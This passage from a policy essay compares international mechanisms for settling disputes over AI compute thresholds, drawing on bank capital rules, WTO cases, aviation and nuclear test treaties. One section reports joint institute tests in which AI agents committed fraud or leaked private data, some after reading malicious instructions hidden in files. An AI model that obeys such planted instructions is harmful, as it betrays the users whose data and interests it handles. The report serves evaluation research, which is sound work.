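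The evidence on cost is mixed. Writing a framework and filing reports is cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects compliance to take only a small fraction of development costs. A power to delay or block a release would cost far more, since a few months can decide which company has the best model.

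Bank regulation provides unusually direct evidence that governments respond to one another's decisions. When Canada first postponed an increase in its output floor, it said it wanted time to consider other countries' timetables. Investment Executive's *OSFI delays Basel capital rule change* notes that this followed a delay in Europe, where regulators had cited American delays and the risk of competitive disadvantage. Canada later froze the floor. OSFI's *Draft Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR) Guideline* explains that applying some of the standards before other countries do "creates competitive challenges for Canada’s banks operating internationally". Britain is letting banks keep their existing models for trading risk until 2028 in case it wants to align with the American rules, according to Eurofi. The latest American plan has prompted calls in the EU for similar relief.

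American state AI laws have moved towards both looser and stricter rules. New York weakened its RAISE Act to match California's law, so in this case harmonisation loosened the rules. Illinois then copied most of the Californian text but added annual audits.

The argument is weakest on avoidance. A bank's home capital rules apply wherever it does business, so a Canadian bank must still meet Canada's requirements when it competes in New York. The EU's AI Act applies mostly to products placed on the EU market. An American developer has the same duties there as a French one, wherever it trained the model, and can escape them only by staying out of that market. A lower threshold in the EU therefore puts European developers at less of a disadvantage than a stricter capital rule puts Canadian banks.

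Avoidance is a serious problem for models that a company never releases, and for treaties that would ban or license training itself, because the place of training can decide whether a rule applies. Belfield proposes to remove states' incentive to be lax by letting them import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. Enforcement would be easier because few companies make the chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced developers' dependence on large concentrations of chips.

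Laxer rules plausibly lead to greater danger, but nobody has measured the effect. A report makes people safer only if the regulator does something useful with it, so a state with a threshold of 10²⁶ and compulsory audits may achieve more than one with a threshold of 10²⁵ whose regulator doesn't read the reports it receives.

Even if the premises held, they would not establish the need for a uniform rule, because a floor would stop the drift just as well if states kept to it. But Canada, the EU, Britain and the United States agreed on the 2017 standards and then delayed or changed them. Agreeing on a number did not remove the competitive pressure, and the number was not legally binding. The agreement still limited the damage, since Canada held its output floor at 67.5% rather than abolishing it.

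### Should states differ until they know more?

The opposing argument treats different national rules as a set of experiments:

1. Nobody yet knows which metric and threshold best identify dangerous models.
2. If states try different rules, the results will show which work better.
3. A state's mistakes will mostly harm that state.
4. Governments will adopt the better rules in time to benefit.

There is good evidence that experts are uncertain about training compute as a metric. In autumn 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Their average answer was 0.28, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Answers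 spread evenly over the five options would have a standard deviation of 1.41, which suggests that many experts held mild views rather than splitting into two strongly opposed groups.

| Statement | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
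| Compute thresholds should identify systems for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to select systems for scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Their experience with the technology and their interest in avoiding regulation could both explain the gap. The researchers call the results suggestive. They invited 379 experts, of whom fewer than half took part and only 116 finished, and they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

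Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives technical reasons to doubt compute thresholds, though Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in the outcome. The company points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama also used less compute. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so at six operations per parameter per token, Llama used about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which has a clear and direct link to harm.

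However, regulators won't learn which rules work just because the rules differ. Outside researchers had noticed for years that banks' risk weights varied, but they lacked the consistent data to separate real differences in risk from differences in method. The Basel Committee made progress by having every bank assess the same borrowers. AI laws differ in their thresholds, duties, definitions of an incident and penalties, so nobody could attribute a better safety record in one state to its threshold. The worst harms are also too rare to compare. Legislators may change a rule before anyone can see its effects, as New York did when it replaced its $5 million distillation test before the law took effect. Nobody will learn whether that test would have caught dangerous small models.

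The claim that mistakes stay local is the argument's weakest point. In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described how a state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition suits the licensing of ice sellers, the subject of the case, but not an AI model that people can download anywhere or one that can attack computers abroad. If one jurisdiction's threshold misses a dangerous model, all the others share the risk.

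Governments also learn slowly. The Basel Committee published its test findings in 2013, agreed on the output floor in 2017 and scheduled it to apply in full from 2028. On the EU's timetable, the floor will not apply in full until nineteen years after the test. The largest training runs are growing so fast that an AI threshold would be obsolete long before such a process ended.

Uncertainty about the metric is therefore a reason to let thresholds differ, but it does not justify each state measuring in its own way. States could keep different thresholds and still require developers to record compute under the same counting rule and results on the same tests. They could then check which models each threshold would have caught, including thresholds that no state had adopted. This is consistent with the answers of the experts, who favoured international harmonisation but opposed a single compute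 threshold. Both views can hold if states harmonise how they measure without all adopting the same number.

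## Who decides when parties measure or interpret differently

States that share a counting rule can still disagree about a particular model. Suppose state B accuses state A of letting a developer skip the report that the imaginary treaty requires above 10²⁵ operations. A might answer that the rule excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, and that the total is below the threshold without it. A might accept B's reading but calculate a total of 9 × 10²⁴ where B calculates 1.2 × 10²⁵. Or A might admit that the model is over the threshold but say that its own statute exempts developers with little revenue.

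Parties can have different kinds of dispute, and a procedure that settles one kind is of little use for the others. Judges can decide whether synthetic data counts, but they need engineers to measure how many operations a data centre performed. Those measurements can't settle whether a state may exempt small companies.

| Subject of the dispute | Procedure | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| What the text means | A ruling that binds both states | World Trade Organization (WTO) cases |
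| What the measurement shows | Both states measure the same thing together | Nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Whether a state may depart from the standard | The state notifies the others, justifies the departure, or both | Civil aviation; WTO cases |

### Beef hormones and the freedom to be stricter

WTO agreements rely on standards that other bodies write. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two UN agencies, writes the food standards. Its standards are voluntary, but a government that ignores them may have to defend its own rule before a WTO panel. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to a permanent court, the Appellate Body.

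The European Communities (EC), as the WTO then called the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. In 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of the six, by 33 votes to 29. Under these standards, three natural hormones needed no residue limit if farmers used them properly, and two synthetic ones were safe below a set limit. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996.

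The case, *EC–Hormones*, depended on the meaning of two phrases in the WTO's agreement on food safety measures. Governments must have rules "based on" international standards, and rules that "conform to" those standards are presumed lawful. Another clause lets a government choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification. The panel treated the two phrases as equivalent, which meant that any rule stricter than Codex broke the general duty and the government had to prove that it qualified for an exception.

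The Appellate Body rejected this reading in January 1998. It reasoned that different words in the same article presumably have different meanings. A rule can therefore be based on a standard while adopting only part of it. The Appellate Body also doubted that governments had meant to make voluntary standards binding without saying so plainly. Choosing a higher level of protection was therefore a right rather than an exception, and the complaining country had to make its case first.

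The EC lost anyway, because a stricter rule still needed a risk assessment that reasonably supported it. The studies it offered dealt mostly with the cancer risk of hormones in general and did not examine residues in meat from cattle given hormones to speed up growth.

The EC kept its ban after the ruling. In July 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate with extra tariffs, up to $116.8 million a year, and Canada up to C$11.3 million. In 2009 the United States settled for a quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the ban stayed in place.

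### Sardines and the standard Europe ignored

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru challenged a 1989 EC regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives in the Mediterranean and the north-east Atlantic. Peruvian companies canned a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed them to call it sardines if they added the name of a country, region or species, as in "Pacific sardines". The WTO's agreement on technical regulations requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their own rules, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

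The Appellate Body decided the case in September 2002. It found the Codex standard relevant because the standard covered the labelling of both fish. It then found that the EC had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation, because the regulation contradicted the standard by prohibiting a name that the standard allowed. Finally, it found that Peru had to prove the standard would have protected European shoppers from confusion, and that Peru had done so with evidence that shoppers in much of Europe did not use the word "sardines" for one species only. The EC changed its regulation the next year.

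The EC had also argued that a standard should count only if Codex had adopted it by consensus, but the Appellate Body disagreed. A standard can therefore be used against a government that voted against it. This gives governments good reason to fight harder over the standard, as the close vote on hormones suggests.

If an AI treaty required thresholds "based on" a standard of 10²⁵ operations, a state that chose 3 × 10²⁴ could rely on *EC–Hormones*, provided it had evidence about models of that size. A state that chose 10²⁶ would be closer to the EC's position in the sardines dispute, because its law would exempt models that the standard covers.

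The comparison is limited because WTO rules restrain governments that regulate too much, while most complaints under an AI safety treaty would be about governments that regulate too little. A WTO complainant is usually a country that has lost exports, and arbitrators could put a figure on lost beef sales. It is hard to see how they would calculate the harm caused by a developer's failure to file a report.

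### Rulings without a court of appeal

WTO members must all agree on appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States began blocking them in 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear an appeal. Panels still rule on disputes, but their reports do not bind anyone while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the EU had brought over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same a month later, after losing several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

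The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The first award, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips, took less than three months. The United States has not joined. WTO members can also adopt a binding interpretation of the agreements by a three-quarters majority, but they never did so in the organisation's first thirty years.

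*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) recommends the WTO's system of "binding arbitration" as a source of ideas for enforceable AI dispute procedures. That system was a reasonable model until one member disabled it by refusing to fill vacancies. An AI treaty could avoid this failure by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive. A powerful state could still disobey a ruling, but it would have to do so openly.

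### Notifying a difference

Civil aviation has a much lighter procedure. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state that cannot or will not follow an international aviation standard must immediately notify ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, states have sixty days to give notice. ICAO then informs every other state. The notifying state needs no permission and does not have to show that its own rule is better.

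Knowing which units a country uses matters to people who cross borders. Pilots set their altimeters by air pressure, which most countries give in hectopascals and the United States gives in inches of mercury. If a controller abroad shortens 992 hectopascals to "992" and an American crew sets 29.92 inches, which is about 1,013 hectopascals, the aircraft will be nearly 600 feet lower than its altimeter shows. Crews can guard against this mistake if they know about the difference in advance.

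Compliance with Article 38 is patchy. ICAO has run mandatory audits of states' safety oversight since 1999 and has repeatedly found that many states have no working procedure for identifying differences and notifying them. When a state files nothing, it may comply with the standard, or it may never have compared its national rules with it. An AI treaty could require each party to file an entry for every item, even if the entry is "no difference". The register would be short because there are only a handful of compute laws in the world, and a developer could use it to see which states count synthetic data.

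Notification works best where each state mainly needs to know what the others do. It gives a government that thinks a neighbour's threshold is dangerously high little more than an official record of that threshold.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a dispute about measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974 and agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic recordings made thousands of kilometres away.

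Seismologists convert the magnitude of the shock waves into a yield with a formula that they fit to explosions of known size. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that transmits more of it. In one commonly used pair of formulas, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

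- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula gives about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials corrected for the geology, so their estimates were never this far off, but experts disagreed about the size of the correction. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

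In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many academic seismologists thought the correction was too small. The CIA changed its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates by about 20%. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem. A 1974 protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past explosions for each testing area, but only once both had ratified the treaty. The United States had not ratified, largely because of doubts about verification, so it did not have the data that would have eased those doubts.

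The two governments got around this with the Joint Verification Experiment. They exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, each with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions on site. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly it shortened, which depends on the yield. American officials put the error at about 30%, compared with a factor of two for distant seismic readings. The two sides also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests each, so their seismologists could adjust the formulas.

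A new protocol in June 1990 let each side measure the other's tests on site, or from seismic stations inside the testing country, when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. Above 35 kilotons, each side could send inspectors to examine the rock, so monitoring began at about a quarter of the limit. The parties had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict a yield exactly.

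The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after its signature and seven weeks after the last Soviet test. The procedure was sound, but it depended on an improvement in political relations whose timing nobody could have planned.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests as a precedent for compute limits and argues that numerical caps pre-empt disputes over vague wording. The cap did prevent disputes over what the limit meant, but the two sides argued for years about how many kilotons the tests had yielded.

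Estimates of another country's training compute could go wrong in the same way. Suppose B estimates the size of A's training runs from the number of chips and how long they were in use, and assumes that they run at 50% of peak speed, as chips do in B's own data centres. If A's chips achieve only 35%, B will estimate a run of 7 × 10²⁴ operations at 10²⁵ and accuse A of hiding it. The two states could settle this by observing one training run in each country and comparing the logs with the outside estimates. They would have to repeat the exercise often, because training software changes every few months, unlike the rock under Kazakhstan. One developer's figure also might not apply to another developer.

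### What draft AI treaties provide

Researchers have written much more about catching violations than about settling disagreements. Koopmanschap and Barten leave how signatories would resolve disputes to separate research. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI institutes oversee audits, with the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. They also describe a draft by Miotti and Wasil in which the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. Belfield proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

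Scher and colleagues provide a full draft text that deals in some way with all three kinds of dispute. Under its counting rule, a developer must count either the operations it actually performed or the equivalent number of half-precision (16-bit) operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two at half precision, a run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴, above the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴. The European Commission's method would count the same run as 6 × 10²³. Switching to 8-bit numbers would not lower the total, because the developer would then have to count the operations it actually performed.

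Even this careful rule does not set the rate for converting one number format into another. The draft also defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

A technical body would deal with many such questions. It could propose changes to technical definitions, and one of its divisions would answer researchers who asked whether their work was allowed. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds for thirty days. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations, and the body could rerun a declared workload to verify the declaration.

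A state with a complaint would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days. If the explanation did not satisfy the complaining state, the dispute would go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

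Dispute resolution is the weakest part of the draft. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. If China suspected an undeclared data centre in Texas, the council could not order an inspection or find a violation unless the United States agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it within twelve hours, although no state had requested one by 2025.

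Scher and colleagues' draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers verify compliance independently and giving them everything the technical body learns. But it also allows a state with credible evidence of a violation to take "protective actions" as a last resort. These may include military strikes on AI hardware, and the council reviews them afterwards. The two parties most likely to accuse each other would therefore have no neutral judge to turn to after a five-day exchange of letters and before the use of force.

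### What AI institutes learned from testing together

Ten governments already have some practice in joint measurement through a network of AI institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

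The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one.

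If a treaty had set a threshold of 95%, the model would have been below it on Singapore's first result and above it on the corrected one. It would still have been below it on the British result. The institutes found the cause because they could read one another's code, which exchanging only scores would not have allowed.

Scores on a reading comprehension test varied more, from 73.3 for Britain to 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The teams had deliberately written different instructions, and the Americans had spent more time improving theirs. None of the scores was wrong, because the exercise had not specified whether to measure what a model does with ordinary instructions or the best it can do. A treaty that uses the term "training compute" without a counting rule leaves a similar choice open.

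The second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third dealt with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* and do not list the United States among the participants.

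One part of the exercise tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. Human annotators marked each attempt as safe or unsafe, and two other models judged the same attempts. The larger agent behaved safely in 46% of cases on average, and the smaller one in 23%.

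The marking was at least as informative as the scores. Depending on the language, one judging model disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, usually because the models were more lenient. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. That disagreement was about what the rule means, although it arose during measurement.

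A higher safety score could also be misleading. The smaller agent protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by about eight percentage points. The Canadian team suspected this was because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The other part tested two open models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and neither model improved much when given more than a million tokens. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, but the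 report's body and summary differ on which model it was.

Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the second model did so on 39. The result of a rule based on these puzzles would therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts, as with the proposed cyber floor. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, also turned up in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so some of those failures may have been the testers' fault.

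The exercises produced better agreement on method than on results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, reports that the members agreed evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. They had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be or what information to withhold. Their first guidance document, completed in July, covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

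The network has no power to make rulings, and its members do not claim to be neutral. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promises that the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which is normal for a government body. A treaty that relied on these institutes to settle disputes would therefore need tests that both sides run, as in 1988, rather than one institute's verdict.

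### One regulator interpreting alone

Without an international procedure, each regulator interprets its own law. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so this account comes from the providers' side.

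Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission make such requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the first of three increasingly severe powers, and predicts that the AI Office's early choices will decide whether providers take the Code of Practice seriously. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings, under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The provider can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

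The Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, a phrase that leaves much open to interpretation. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab judged in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that most of the summaries it had found fell short. The companies that published them presumably disagreed. The AI Office will decide first, and no government outside the EU has a formal say, even though the same models are sold worldwide.

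This arrangement is quick. The office was asking questions within a month, while Peru waited eighteen months for its final ruling on sardines. But the office's answer about what counts as training compute does not bind regulators in California or South Korea, so a developer may have to defend two different totals for one model. A treaty could reduce this problem without creating a court by requiring regulators to publish draft interpretations for other parties to comment on. WTO members that are not parties to a dispute already have a similar right to submit their views.

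### Secrets, security and delay

Companies will object that joint measurement exposes trade secrets. A government that sees the logs of a training run could learn how a developer trains its models, and might pass the logs to a competitor. Nuclear testing offers a partial answer. Measurements close to a bomb could have revealed its design, so the 1990 protocol allowed the testing side to fit devices that blocked everything except the signal needed for the yield. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that inspectors look at code and data on site, under supervision, and leave with no storage devices. To check a compute total, inspectors would mostly need to know which chips ran, for how long and how hard. This information is much less sensitive than the model itself.

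Capability tests are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the testers must be able to use the model. The network's first exercise and the hacking tests avoided this problem by using open models, but closed models would be a treaty's main focus. Some test material is also dangerous, and Canada's institute has suggested being open about methods while withholding data that could help someone build a weapon. Another government would then have to accept part of the result without being able to check it.

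National security exceptions are a more serious obstacle. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war. In 2019, a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could at least check whether those circumstances existed. The United States rejects that view and says each government decides for itself. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. An exception this wide could cover most of the training runs that other governments worry about.

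The usual reply is to inspect sensitive sites differently. Scher and colleagues would use automated monitoring at these sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists into their nuclear test sites, but by then both had decided that they wanted the treaty to work, and treaty wording cannot create that willingness. A treaty can still require a state to notify the others whenever it relies on the exception, so that they know which facilities are missing from the reported totals.

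Delay is another problem. The hormones case took two years to reach a final ruling and another eighteen months to reach sanctions. A developer could release several models in that time. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets far shorter deadlines, but they are for a state's reply, not for a decision about who is right.

Slow rulings do less harm when the dispute is about what a rule means. A decision that synthetic data counts towards a threshold will apply to every later model, even if the model that caused the dispute is obsolete. Until the ruling, a treaty could treat the disputed model as above the threshold, as the EU does while the Commission considers a provider's arguments. If the threshold triggers a reporting duty, a mistake would mean some unnecessary paperwork for the developer. But if it triggers a ban on training, any party could halt a rival's project for months by filing a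 complaint, so such a treaty would need a much faster judge.
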